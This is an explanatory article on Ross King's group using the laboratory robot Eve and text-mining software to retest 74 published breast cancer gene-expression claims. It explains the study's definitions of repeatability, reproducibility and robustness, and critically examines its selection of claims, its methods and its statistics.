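# Ross King's robot tests of published breast cancer findings

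## The replication problem, the robot Eve and three meanings of confirmation

Replication means doing an experiment again to see whether the result holds. Ross D. King, a professor at the University of Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, builds laboratory robots that run experiments directed by artificial intelligence. His group used one of them, Eve, to retest published findings about breast cancer. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) tested 74 "statements", short claims of the form "drug X raises (or lowers) the activity of gene Y". They found evidence of repeatability for 43 statements and of reproducibility or robustness for 22. Repeatability, reproducibility and robustness have narrow meanings in the study, and a reader who takes them in their everyday sense will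 misread both numbers.

### Why few results get a second test

Biomedical researchers seldom repeat one another's experiments, and when they do, they often get a different result. Roper and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature* in which more than 70% of respondents had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. The survey's response rate is unknown because *Nature* recruited people by emailing its readers and advertising on social media. Only 203 of the 1,576 respondents gave medicine as their main field.

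Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical researchers’ perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, make these criticisms and report a survey of their own. They wrote to authors from 400 randomly chosen biomedical journals and got 1,630 usable replies, a response rate of 7%. Of those who replied, 72% thought that biomedicine had a reproducibility crisis, and 47% had at some point failed to replicate another team's study. Another 43% had never tried, so about 82% of those who had tried had failed at least once. Both surveys give the share of researchers with at least one failed replication, not the share of published findings that would fail, which is much harder to measure.

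Incentives explain much of this neglect. Roper and colleagues note that replication studies are hard to fund and publish, and that the original authors can react badly to having their results doubted. Cobey's survey supports the first two points: 83% of respondents thought that funding would be harder to find for a replication than for a new study, 67% thought that their institution valued new studies more, and a quarter of those who had tried to replicate another team's work had no plans to publish the attempt. Peer review doesn't replace replication because, as Szabo points out in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing* (2026), reviewers assess whether a manuscript looks plausible and coherent but do not repeat the experiments.

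A laboratory willing and able to pay to repeat a published experiment may still not know exactly what to do. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, a large manual effort that reported in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers and managed to repeat 50. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found that the data needed to compute the original effect size were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193. Written methods are often vague too. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, discusses a yeast protocol that says to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight". Overnight could mean 12 hours or 24, and shaking could mean 20 revolutions per minute or 400. These differences can put the cells in different physiological states and change the results.

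Differences between the cells themselves can also prevent replication. Much cancer research uses cell lines, which are populations of cells descended from one patient's tumour that keep dividing in culture. Many laboratories keep their own stocks of the same line, and the stocks drift apart genetically. *The secret lives of cancer cell lines* compares 27 strains of MCF7, a breast cancer line that Roper's team also used. Only 35% of the small protein-altering mutations appeared in all 27 strains, and 29% appeared in just one. According to the review *Multilevel classification framework for breast cancer cell selection*, almost 75% of the compounds that worked on some MCF7 strains were completely inactive in others. *Genetic variability in a frozen batch of MCF-7 cells* reports marked differences even within one frozen lot from one cell bank, which the routine identity test missed. A drug can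 therefore have a real effect on one laboratory's MCF7 cells and none on another's, even if neither laboratory made a mistake.

Roper and colleagues think that fraud is probably a relatively rare cause. They also believe that most laboratories can repeat their own published results, which would place the trouble in the move from one laboratory to another. King restates the belief in 2026 and infers from it that, when a repeatable result fails elsewhere, the published protocol or context probably left something out. The inference is reasonable, but the premise is an opinion, and Cobey's figures sit a little awkwardly with it. Of the 874 respondents who had tried to replicate a published study of their own, 43% had failed at least once. (One failure in a career is compatible with "generally can", so this is far from a refutation.)

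### King's robots and the DARPA project

While at Aberystwyth in the late 1990s, King had the idea of automating scientific research, as he recalls in Robohub's *What I’ve learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026). He and his colleagues call a machine that does this a robot scientist. It forms hypotheses, devises experiments to test them, runs the experiments with laboratory robotics, updates the probability it assigns to each hypothesis, and starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop because each round's results feed into the next. The first robot scientist, Adam, studied yeast. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adam produced 20 hypotheses about which genes encode 13 of yeast's enzymes, and that its experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses.

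King's group built Eve, its second robot, for the early stages of drug discovery. Drug companies usually begin by having a robot run every compound in a large library through an assay, a quick test of whether a compound has the wanted effect. Williams, Bilsland and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs*, describe a procedure that tests fewer compounds. Eve first screens a random part of the library, then retests the promising compounds several times at several doses to weed out false positives. Its software fits a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, and picks the next batch by favouring compounds with high predicted activity and those whose predictions are most uncertain. Eve tests that batch, adds the results to the model and repeats the cycle. In one trial, Williams and colleagues began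 with 4,800 screened compounds and tested 96 more in each of three rounds. People still defined the problem, engineered the assays, kept the machine supplied and started some of the programs by hand.

Some of Eve's useful work happened without the loop, which gets most of the attention in accounts of the robot. The main discovery in the 2015 paper was that TNP-470, a compound first investigated against cancer, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at roughly a thousandth of the concentration needed to block the human version. This finding came from screening and retesting about 1,600 known drugs, a library that Williams and colleagues considered too small for the learning software. King said in the Robohub interview that Eve "optimises a process, rather than doing pure science".

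Roper and colleagues switched off the loop for the breast cancer work because their hypotheses came from published papers and did not need revising after each result. They used Eve for its robotics, which can dispense drugs, cells and reagents into hundreds of tiny wells more accurately than a person can. Two teams operated the system in the same laboratory, months apart, with closely related protocols. The paper describes the testing as "semi-automated" because some steps remained manual.

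The hypotheses came from breast cancer papers that Roper and her six co-authors, from universities in Manchester, Cambridge, Chicago, London and Gothenburg, had already collected for a programme called Big Mechanism. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced the programme in February 2014. DARPA's *Big Mechanism Seeks the “Whys” Hidden in Big Data* (2014) set out a plan for computers to read cancer papers, extract fragments of the molecular pathways that make cells cancerous, assemble the fragments into large causal models, and work out where an intervention might help. Paul Cohen, the programme's manager, described the literature as fragmentary and sometimes contradictory. Any errors in the papers would carry over into a model built from them, so anyone building one has a reason to test the pieces. The University of Cambridge lists DARPA, Britain's Engineering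 and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Swedish AI programme WASP as funders.

### Gene expression and the two cell lines

Most genes carry the instructions for a protein. To use a gene, a cell copies it into a molecule called messenger RNA and then builds the protein from the copy. Gene expression is how actively the cell does this, and Roper and colleagues measured it by the amount of messenger RNA. Cancer researchers care about gene expression because many tumours grow when certain genes are too active or not active enough. A drug that changes the expression of such a gene may slow the disease or cause a side effect.

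The team used two human breast cancer cell lines. MCF7 is the most studied breast cancer cell line, with more than 25,000 publications. Its cells have receptors for the hormone oestrogen, which drives the growth of many breast tumours. MDA-MB-231 is "triple negative", meaning its cells lack the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and a third marker called HER2. Because the two lines represent quite different forms of the disease, different results are sometimes expected. For example, a drug that works through the oestrogen receptor should affect MCF7 but may well do nothing in MDA-MB-231.

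### Repeatable, reproducible, robust

Take an invented statement, "drug X lowers the expression of gene Y", and suppose that the original authors found this in MCF7 cells.

Roper and colleagues count the statement as repeatable if at least one of their two teams found a statistically significant change in at least one of the two cell lines. Their written definition requires evidence "for replication of a result", which suggests that the change should match the published one, but their table of repeatable statements includes changes in the opposite direction. If X consistently raised Y in MDA-MB-231, the claim that X lowers Y would still count as repeatable. The label therefore means that Eve's measurements agreed with each other, whether or not they agreed with the paper.

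The other two labels do require the published direction. The statement is reproducible if X significantly lowers Y in the cell line used in the original study, here MCF7. It is robust if X lowers Y in a different line. Robustness is minor when the original result was in MCF7 and the confirmation is in MDA-MB-231. It is major when the original result was in neither line (say in T-47D, another breast cancer line) and the confirmation is in either. The paper has no name for the reverse of the minor case, a result first seen in MDA-MB-231 and confirmed in MCF7.

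| Original finding: X lowers Y in | Significant result with Eve | Labels in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| MCF7 | X lowers Y in MCF7 | Repeatable, reproducible |
| MCF7 | X lowers Y in MDA-MB-231 | Repeatable, robust (minor) |
| T-47D | X lowers Y in MCF7 or MDA-MB-231 | Repeatable, robust (major) |
| MCF7 | X raises Y in either line | Repeatable only |

A statement can have more than one label, since X might lower Y in both cell lines. The unit is always the statement, not the paper. A paper usually makes many claims besides the one that Eve tested, and several of the 74 statements come from the same paper as another. The University of Cambridge nevertheless announced that "22 papers" were found to be reproducible, and Chalmers wrote of results from 74 papers.

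None of the labels requires repeating the original protocol. Roper and colleagues tested every statement with their own standard procedure, because published protocols are often incomplete and text-mining software could not extract enough detail for a robot to follow. A confirmed finding therefore held up in a different laboratory and usually with a different method, which is stronger evidence than an exact repeat would give. But the change of method might also explain a failure, so a failure is weaker evidence against the finding than a failed exact repeat would be.

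Other people use these words differently. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, calls the terminology confused and traces its history, and *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* finds contradictory definitions still in use. Roper and colleagues start from metrology, the science of measurement, where repeatability and reproducibility describe how closely repeated measurements agree. Repeatability is agreement under the same procedure, operators, equipment and location over a short time; reproducibility is agreement when the location, operators or equipment may change. They call their own definitions consistent with these, but the two sets are only loosely similar, because a metrologist measures how close two readings of Y are, whereas the robot study tested whether X affects Y at all.

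In a 2019 report, the US National Academies use "reproducibility" differently, to mean getting the same results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. For the invented statement, that would mean rerunning the original authors' calculations on their own measurements, without testing any cells. They use "replicability" to mean consistent results across studies that each collect new data on the same question, a term that covers everything Eve did. Roper and colleagues don't use this vocabulary because they consider it too computational, though they grant that its "replicability" is close to their "robust".

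King's 2026 definitions cite the 2022 paper but are broader. He now calls a result reproducible if it survives a relevant change in conditions, such as a new operator, laboratory, instrument or independently prepared material. Two teams who use the same robot and both find that X lowers Y would partly meet this definition, because the operators differ, whereas the 2022 label needs only one team's result. King's definition of robustness is also more demanding than before. It requires the conclusion to hold across "an explicitly relevant range" of conditions, biological systems or analytical choices. A single confirmation in MDA-MB-231, which was enough for the label in 2022, adds one cell line to that range.

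## How claims were taken from papers and tested on the robot

### From papers to statements

Roper and colleagues began with 12,260 full papers they had gathered for Big Mechanism. They had searched the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, for "breast cancer" and its synonyms together with the names of breast cancer cell lines. Using open-access papers let the software read full texts rather than just abstracts, but excluded papers behind a paywall. The search also returned papers that only touch on breast cancer. One of the 74 statements comes from *Cordycepin Regulates GSK-3β/β-Catenin Signaling in Human Leukemia Cells* (Ko, Lu and colleagues, 2013), in which MCF7 was only one of several comparisons.

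The team then ran the papers through text-mining software from the UK's National Centre for Text Mining. One component marks the names of genes and chemicals. A program called EventMine then looks for "events", such as a gene being expressed or a drug suppressing something. Miwa, Pyysalo and colleagues (2013) describe its four steps in *Wide coverage biomedical event extraction using multiple partially overlapping corpora*. The invented sentence "Drug X reduced the expression of gene Y" can illustrate them.

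EventMine first picks out trigger words, here "expression", which signals a gene-expression event, and "reduced", which signals negative regulation. It then links the triggers to their participants, attaching Y to "expression" and X to "reduced" as the cause. Next, it combines the links into one structure (X reduces the expression of Y). Finally, it checks whether the authors denied the event or only speculated about it. At each step, statistical classifiers trained on hand-annotated sentences make the decision.

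A mistake at any step can make the extracted event wrong, and in 2013 mistakes were common. On a test set about human blood cells, EventMine found 51% of the events annotators had marked, and 65% of the events it reported were right. Miwa and colleagues also hand-checked 261 events of kinds the annotators had not covered, and judged 151 correct, 25 acceptable and 85 wrong.

Claims that a drug raises or lowers something are particularly hard to extract because the software has to get two linked events right. *A novel corpus of molecular to higher-order events* (2023) gives software's scores on papers about a lung disease, where 100 means finding every event and reporting no false ones. The software scored above 91 at spotting the words that signal raising or lowering, but only 36 and 41 at extracting the complete events.

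EventMine extracted 35,925 statements from the breast cancer papers, each stored on an "index card", a small data file that records the interaction, the evidence for it and the paper it came from. Some of these statements will not be findings, because an extracted event may be a hypothesis, a speculated outcome or a result from an unclear outside source (Zerva, Batista-Navarro and colleagues, 2017, *Using uncertainty to link and rank evidence from biomedical literature*). In one hand-annotated collection of 36,858 events, Zerva and colleagues classed 8.1% as uncertain.

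Roper and colleagues describe all 35,925 statements as predicted results about drugs changing gene expression, but the software labeled only 9,393 of them, about a quarter, as gene-expression events.

### Choosing 74 statements

The team had the resources to test only a tiny fraction of the statements and chose the ones it considered most significant for medicine. The first filter kept statements about small molecules affecting gene expression, because the robot's test could measure only these effects. The second kept genes that appear in either of two computer models of breast cancer, one centred on RAS, a family of growth-signalling genes, and the other on ESR1, the gene for the oestrogen receptor. The third removed compounds that were unsuitable or hard to buy.

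Matching by name linked 9,413 statements to a gene in one of the models. Only 3,474 still matched when the team required "grounding", a reasonably confident link between the name in the text and an entry in a protein database. The other matches relied on the name alone and could be wrong, because biologists often use one name for several related molecules. Only 2,172 statements involved a compound known to be on sale. These counts overlap, and Roper and colleagues do not say how many statements passed every automatic filter.

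People made the final selection, looking for cancer drugs, candidate cancer drugs and common dietary supplements, and favouring cheaper compounds. This left 74 statements from 64 papers, covering 24 compounds. Thirteen of the statements are about curcumin, from turmeric, and seven are about resveratrol, another plant compound sold as a supplement. Roper and colleagues call curcumin's pharmacology "complex and controversial".

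The 74 are therefore not a random sample of the 35,925 statements, let alone of breast cancer research. They over-represent famous genes and cheap, popular compounds. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because well-studied genes may yield more reliable findings, while supplements may attract weaker studies. The share of the 74 that Eve confirmed can't be used as an estimate for the literature as a whole.

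### What human readers found in the papers

After the laboratory work, members of the team read the original papers behind the 43 repeatable statements to see whether the software had understood them. They concluded that it had "generally done a good job". By their count it had produced four false positives, where the readers could not find the claim in the paper, and had reversed the direction of one claim. (The drug fulvestrant raised the gene ERBB3 in the original paper; the software recorded a decrease.)

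Their own table has six statements, not four, for which the readers recorded no direction of change: daidzein and BRCA2, resveratrol and p53, silibinin and PTEN, curcumin and STAT3, silibinin and uPA, and NAC and VEGFA. According to a footnote, the first refers to a different paper, but excluding it would still leave five. For three other statements, the readers found a direction where the software had extracted none.

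Footnotes qualify another nine statements, and they show the kinds of thing that the software missed:

- **Someone else's result.** The claim that curcumin lowers MMP-9 comes from Rahmani, Al Zohairy and colleagues (2014), in *Curcumin*, a review article that lists several other groups' experiments. It has no single original experiment to confirm. The statement about hesperidin and p53 also refers to another paper, which used NALM-6 cells.
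- **A different molecule.** The etoposide paper concerns a splice variant of p53, a version that cells make by joining the pieces of the gene's RNA differently. The paclitaxel paper concerns phosphorylated STAT3, a chemically modified form of the protein, and not how much STAT3 the cell makes.
- **No significant effect.** Two papers reported the decrease in question as "not significant": 4OHT (the active form of tamoxifen) on AKT1, and curcumin on PDK1. EventMine's fourth step looks for denial and speculation, not for statistical significance.
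- **Altered cells.** The claim that pterostilbene, a compound found in blueberries, lowers ESR1 comes from Pan, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Estrogen Receptor-α36 Is Involved in Pterostilbene-Induced Apoptosis and Anti-Proliferation*. They worked with MCF7 cells engineered to overproduce a short variant of the oestrogen receptor, and it was this variant that pterostilbene reduced.
- **An effect that depends on the dose.** Resveratrol could either raise or lower TXNIP, depending on its concentration.

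The cordycepin statement, from the leukaemia paper, is the most awkward of the nine. Ko and colleagues found that cordycepin reduced β-catenin, the protein encoded by the gene CTNNB1, in three leukaemia lines. They reported no significant effect in solid-tumour lines, including MCF7, apart from a slight reduction in one liver cancer line. Roper's readers acknowledge that the text claims no effect, but they saw one in a figure and recorded a decrease in MCF7. They later labelled the statement "robust", although it rests on a reading that Ko's text contradicts.

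Of the 43 statements, 16 have a missing or reversed direction or a qualifying footnote. Many of the 16 are still usable claims, so that count is not an error rate, but it is well above four plus one.

The readers also had to work out which cells each claim was about, because the software only searched papers for the names of Eve's two cell lines. They found that 19 of the 43 claims concerned MCF7, and four of those also concerned MDA-MB-231. One claim was unclear, and the other 23 concerned neither line.

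Nobody reports doing the same check on the other 31 statements, for which Eve found no significant change. Some of these may have failed because the original paper never made the claim, which would affect any failure rate calculated from the 74.

### The laboratory run

Both teams used plates with 384 wells. A dispensing machine put each compound into four wells, at a final concentration of 10 micromolar, and another machine added the cells. After 24 hours the robot removed the liquid from three of the four wells, washed the cells and broke them open to release their RNA. The teams pooled the contents of the three wells and froze them for later measurement. They used the fourth well to estimate how many cells were still alive, because a drug that kills cells may change the activity of many genes at once. The published tables do not include these survival figures.

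The robot later mixed the thawed material with the chemicals for measuring RNA and split each mixture across four wells. These four measurements can reveal a pipetting error, but they aren't independent evidence about the drug because they all come from the same pool of treated cells. Independent evidence requires a fresh treatment. Each team pooled its data over three repeat experiments.

The written protocol lists one manual step in this sequence, adding the gene-specific probes. People had also read the papers and chosen the compounds. The published list of probes appears to contain an error, because it gives the same catalogue number for two different genes, ERBB3 and RASSF1. If the number is right, the test of 4OHT on RASSF1 measured the wrong gene, but a typing error in the list would not have affected the test.

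The paper also appears to give two sources for the MCF7 cells, the American cell bank ATCC in one place and the supplier Sigma in another. This matters because MCF7 cells are not all alike.

Having two teams repeat the work months apart helps catch errors caused by one person's technique, a bad batch of cells or problems on a particular day, but it does much less to catch errors in the method itself. One caption refers to "two different protocols", but as written they are almost the same, with the same dose, exposure time, dispensers and control gene. If 10 micromolar was too little of some drug, both teams would have missed its effect, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that it had none.

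### Measuring gene expression with PCR

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. First, an enzyme copies the cells' messenger RNA into DNA. Each cycle roughly doubles the target, and a probe gives off more light as the copies build up. The machine records the cycle at which the light crosses a fixed threshold, called the CT. A sample with more RNA at the start needs fewer cycles, so a lower CT means higher expression, with each cycle of difference corresponding to a factor of two.

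A raw CT also depends on how many cells were in the well. To correct for this, both teams measured a control gene, GusB, on the assumption that the drugs leave it alone. Suppose that drug X gives these invented readings:

| Sample | CT of gene Y | CT of GusB | Difference (ΔCT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Cells treated with X | 27 | 21 | 6 |

Gene Y crosses the threshold three cycles later in the treated cells, which on its own would suggest an eightfold drop. But GusB is one cycle late as well, so the treated sample contained only half as much RNA to begin with, perhaps because X killed some of the cells. The comparative CT method subtracts one difference from the other:

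ΔΔCT = 6 − 4 = 2

relative expression = 2^(−ΔΔCT) = 2^(−2) = 1/4

X has cut the expression of Y to a quarter of its normal level.

The calculation fails if the drug changes GusB itself. If X halved GusB and did nothing to Y, the GusB reading would rise from 20 to 21, the ΔCT would fall from 4 to 3, and Y would seem to have doubled. Using several control genes would make this error easier to notice, but the protocols list only one. They also don't specify the untreated sample that the method needs for comparison, and team 2's account includes the puzzling statement that "we were not comparing between test and control experiments".

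### What a standard protocol gives up

Copying each original experiment would have been much slower. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried this, publishing detailed plans for replicating experiments from 29 papers. According to *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (2021), the project completed the planned work for 18 of them. For four of the other 11, it started experiments but stopped without any result. A single protocol let Roper's teams test all 74 statements in the same way, but it ignored the dose, the timing and often the cells used in the original work.

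Ko and colleagues used cordycepin at 50 to 200 micromolar, at least five times Eve's dose. Pan and colleagues exposed cells to as much as 30 micromolar of pterostilbene for up to 72 hours. Such differences in dose and duration can change the result. The review *Cancer Prevention and Treatment with Polyphenols* describes an experiment in which 10 micromolar of curcumin did not affect MMP-9 expression in MDA-MB-231 cells, while 20 and 40 micromolar reduced it significantly after 48 and 72 hours. A test at 10 micromolar for 24 hours could easily miss that effect.

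Roper and colleagues list five limitations of their approach. Eve's hardware and software could not run the experiments without people, and the text mining can extract only simple information. They tested only simple claims about a compound and a gene, used two related PCR protocols, and studied two cell lines from one kind of cancer. They do not mention the selection of the statements, which limits what can be concluded from the totals at least as much as any of the five.

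Elsewhere they acknowledge a further assumption, that the amount of a protein rises and falls with the amount of its messenger RNA. They needed it because many of the original papers measured protein, whereas Eve measured RNA. The assumption often holds, but cells also control protein levels by changing how fast they break proteins down. Ko and colleagues traced the loss of β-catenin in leukaemia cells to faster breakdown of the protein, which need not change the amount of its RNA. *Histone deacetylase inhibitor, Trichostatin A induces ubiquitin-dependent cyclin D1 degradation* (Alao, Stavropoulou and colleagues, 2006) describes a drug that makes MCF7 cells destroy the protein cyclin D1 before the activity of its gene falls, so the result of an RNA test could depend on when the RNA is measured.

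Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic O-GlcNAcylation coordinates etoposide-triggered tumor cell pyroptosis by regulating p53 stability*, treated two other human cancer cell lines with the drug etoposide and measured p53 protein and messenger RNA. The protein increased with the dose, but the messenger RNA did not change. A PCR test measures messenger RNA, so it would have come out negative for the claim "etoposide raises p53" in those cells, even though the claim is true of the protein.

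## What was confirmed, what was not, and how strong the evidence is

Of the 74 statements, 43 were found to be repeatable. Roper and colleagues list 6 as reproducible, 4 as robust in the minor sense (first seen in MCF7, confirmed in MDA-MB-231) and 12 as robust in the major sense (first seen in neither line). These add up to the paper's total of 22, but the claim that SAHA lowers CCND1 appears on two lists, so there are 21 different statements.

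| Label | Confirmed statements |
|---|---|
| Reproducible (6) | 4OHT lowers ESR1 and AKT1; SAHA lowers CCND1; curcumin lowers CTNNB1; fulvestrant raises ERBB3 and lowers MAPT |
| Robust, minor (4) | SAHA lowers CCND1; cordycepin lowers CTNNB1; 4OHT raises MAPT; doxorubicin raises STAT3 |
| Robust, major (12) | Quercetin raises CASP3 and lowers ESR1; EGCG lowers CTNNB1; doxorubicin lowers EGFR and HIF1A; silibinin lowers MMP-2; curcumin lowers MMP-9 and PDK1; paclitaxel raises p21; caffeic acid raises p53; letrozole lowers PGR; melatonin lowers VEGFA |

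The published tables give the direction of each change and its statistical significance, but not its size. A drug that reliably cut a gene's expression by 5% would look the same in them as one that cut it by 90%.

### Three cases

SAHA, also called vorinostat, is a cancer drug that blocks a family of enzymes called histone deacetylases. CCND1 is the gene for cyclin D1, a protein that helps control cell division. Both teams found that SAHA lowered CCND1 in both cell lines, as the original paper had reported. No other confirmed statement held for both teams in both cell lines. Other studies support this finding. *Negative effect of cyclin D1 overexpression on recurrence-free survival* reports that vorinostat lowered cyclin D1 in lung cancer cells and more than doubled a chemical mark on the packaging of the gene's control region, which may be how the drug reduces the gene's activity. The related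 drug that Alao and colleagues studied also reduces CCND1 activity in MCF7 cells.

The results for etoposide and p53 were equally consistent, but they contradicted the extracted claim. The claim was that etoposide, a chemotherapy drug, raises p53, and both teams found a decrease in both cell lines. It appears to come from *The p53 Isoform Δ133p53β Promotes Cancer Stem Cell Potential* (Arsic, Gadea and colleagues, 2015). Cells make at least 12 versions of the p53 protein from one gene. Arsic's team found that etoposide increased a group of short versions in MCF7 and in a subline of MDA-MB-231. In MCF7 it also stabilised the full-length protein, which can raise the amount of protein without any extra messenger RNA. Roper's team measured only RNA and identified its p53 probe by catalogue number, without explaining which versions the probe detects, so its findings and those of Arsic's team could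 both be right.

The result for resveratrol and PTEN is harder to reconcile with the original paper, which reported that resveratrol raised PTEN, a tumour-suppressing gene, in MCF7. Team 2 found that resveratrol lowered PTEN in both MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, with some of the smallest p-values in the study, while Team 1 found nothing significant in either. Roper and colleagues comment that this does not invalidate the original result but "does raise questions about its reproducibility". Eve's result is also open to question, because *Integrin αvβ3 in the Mediating Effects of Dihydrotestosterone and Resveratrol*, a 2020 review, describes resveratrol as raising PTEN in breast cancer cell lines.

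### How often the direction matched

Roper and colleagues do not report how many of the 43 repeatable changes went the way the original papers said, but their table allows a count. In 22 statements the change matched the direction that the human readers found in the paper, and in 13 it was the opposite. Two were mixed or ambiguous: quercetin lowered the gene NFKB1 in one cell line and raised it in the other, and the paper on resveratrol and TXNIP had reported both directions. For the other six, the readers had found no direction to compare. (This 22 matches the paper's 22 only by coincidence. It counts SAHA once and includes pterostilbene lowering ESR1, which Roper's lists leave out, presumably because the original authors used engineered cells.)

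Tossing a coin for each of the 35 clear cases would produce a split at least as favourable as 22 to 13 about 9% of the time. Even that comparison overstates the evidence, because the papers claimed a decrease in 22 of the 35 cases and the teams measured one in 23. Two unrelated lists with those numbers of decreases would match in about 19 cases on average, and in 22 or more about 22% of the time. The agreement is what one would expect if the literature were somewhat informative about Eve's results, but it would not be much less likely if the literature were no guide at all.

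The lean towards decreases is extreme in team 2's MCF7 data, where 20 of the 21 significant results are decreases. All 12 published decreases in this group were decreases again, but five of the six published increases became decreases. In one of those five, team 2 saw p21, a gene that p53 switches on, fall with doxorubicin. Doxorubicin belongs to the same class of drugs as etoposide, and Arsic and colleagues saw p21 rise in MCF7 cells treated with etoposide. They write that the DNA damage from these drugs strongly activates p53 signalling.

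A general downward shift in team 2's MCF7 readings would produce this pattern. Expression of the control gene GusB might have risen under treatment, the untreated comparison sample might have been unusual, or the 10 micromolar concentration might have been toxic enough to reduce the expression of many genes at once. The published tables aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and some of the decreases are probably real. But 9 of the 21 confirmed statements rest entirely on a decrease that team 2 measured in MCF7. King warned in 2026 that a robot can repeat a systematic error "with exceptional precision", and neither more readings nor a better significance test would remove such an error.

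The single increase in the group, fulvestrant raising ERBB3, is more convincing because it went against the trend. It also makes biological sense, because fulvestrant breaks down the oestrogen receptor and the teams saw no change in MDA-MB-231, which lacks that receptor. The finding that 4OHT raises MAPT makes little biological sense. 4OHT also acts on the oestrogen receptor, and the original finding was in MCF7, yet the only significant result came from MDA-MB-231. The study still counts this as a confirmation under its definition of "robust".

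### What the p-values mean

The teams decided significance with a sign test, which counts how many readings went up and how many went down. Suppose that drug X has no effect on gene Y and a team takes ten readings. Each is equally likely to land above or below the normal level, so the chance that exactly two of the ten go down is

45 / 2^10 = 45 / 1024 = 0.0439

This isn't yet a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The team must also include the chances of one reading going down and of none:

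(45 + 10 + 1) / 1024 = 0.055

The two-sided p-value, which counts lopsided results in either direction, is double this figure, or 0.109. This is well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The p-value printed for caffeic acid raising p53 is 0.0439453, or 45/1024. No correct sign test on up to 18 readings, one-sided or two-sided, gives that number. Every p-value in the table, including this one, equals the probability of one exact count. This suggests that the team left out the probabilities of more extreme outcomes. The raw counts are unpublished, so this is an inference, but it fits all of the printed values. Where every reading agreed, there is no more extreme outcome in that direction, so the printed figure is a correct one-sided p-value.

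Five of the 21 confirmed statements are not significant at the 5% level when their tests are recalculated as two-sided. These statements are that caffeic acid raises p53, 4OHT lowers ESR1, 4OHT raises MAPT, cordycepin lowers CTNNB1, and EGCG (a compound in tea) lowers CTNNB1. The last four each have a printed p-value of 0.03125, which fits either five out of five readings agreeing with the statement or seven out of eight. The two-sided p-value would be 0.063 in the first case and 0.070 in the second.

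A one-sided test is defensible when a paper has already predicted the direction of the change, and only caffeic acid would fail such a test. That reasoning does not apply to the repeatable label, because the label accepts a change in either direction. Under a two-sided test, seven of the 43 repeatable statements would lose the label. These are the same five statements and the two on curcumin's effects on p300 and STAT3.

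Roper and colleagues are also inconsistent about which test they used for significance. In their results section, they say they used the sign test. In their methods section, they say they used the sign test to find the direction of the changes and a two-tailed t-test, which accounts for the size of the changes, to find significance. The printed values fit the sign test, and no t-test results appear.

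A larger problem is the number of tests. Each statement had up to four chances to pass, from two teams and two cell lines, and Roper and colleagues report no correction for this. If all four tests were independent and each had a 5% false-positive rate, a statement about a drug with no effect would pass at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.185

Across 74 statements, that gives about 14 false positives, roughly half in the published direction. The real number may be lower. A sign test on a few readings often can't have a false positive rate of exactly 5% (with six readings, the two-sided rate is about 3%). Some combinations were also impossible because MDA-MB-231 lacks ESR1, and correlated errors would put several false positives on the same statement, so fewer statements would be affected. But the number could also be higher, because using the probability of only the exact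 outcome, without adding that of more extreme ones, lets more false positives through. With ten readings, about 11% of tests on an inactive drug would pass.

Forty-three is still about three times 14, so luck in independent tests is unlikely to explain the whole total, though it more plausibly explains some of the individual statements. The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here up to 296. Only two results in the table would pass it, resveratrol and silibinin each lowering PTEN in MCF7. The resveratrol result contradicts its source paper, and the silibinin result began as a text-mining error. Gentler corrections would keep more results. SAHA and CCND1 would also pass easily if their four tests were pooled, because together they imply about 40 readings, nearly all of them decreases.

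All of these calculations assume that the readings are independent, which may be their weakest assumption. Each team pooled its data over three repeat experiments, but the printed values imply as many as 18 readings in one test, so some readings must have come from the same experiment, and perhaps from the same pool of treated cells. If one pool happened to have low PTEN, four readings from it could be counted as four independent decreases in the sign test. Three independent experiments are too few to reach significance on a sign test, because even three decreases out of three give a two-sided p-value of 0.25.

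### Agreement between the teams

Team 2 obtained a significant result for 36 statements and team 1 for 9. Only two statements, SAHA on CCND1 and etoposide on p53, were significant for both teams. If both teams tested all 74 statements and their results were unrelated, about four would overlap by chance. But no statement had a significant increase from one team and a significant decrease from the other.

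In the University of Cambridge announcement, King attributed the biggest difference to who carries out the experiment, "because every person is different". The small overlap is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Team 1's p-values imply at most nine readings per test, about half of team 2's maximum, so team 1 would have missed more real effects even if both teams had worked identically. The teams also worked months apart, perhaps with different batches of cells. If people do matter this much on a shared robot with nearly the same protocol, then the manual steps, or something else that varied between the two runs, strongly affected the results.

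### Discoveries from mistakes

Roper and colleagues describe two of their results as serendipitous. The software had extracted the claims that silibinin, a compound from milk thistle, lowers PTEN and lowers uPA. Human readers could not find either claim in the source papers, but team 2 found significant decreases in both genes in MCF7. Roper and colleagues use these results to answer an old objection that machines can't make lucky discoveries because they don't make mistakes. Here, two of the software's mistakes led to experiments that nobody had planned.

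This is a fair answer to the objection but weak evidence about silibinin, because both results come from the group in which 20 of 21 changes were decreases, and team 1 confirmed neither. As a rough check, six statements gave no direction, including the two about silibinin, and in four of them the measured change matched the direction the software had extracted. That is about the same rate as for the claims that readers did find in the papers (22 of 35). Six cases are too few to prove much, but a test that confirmed misreadings about as often as real findings would not distinguish between them.

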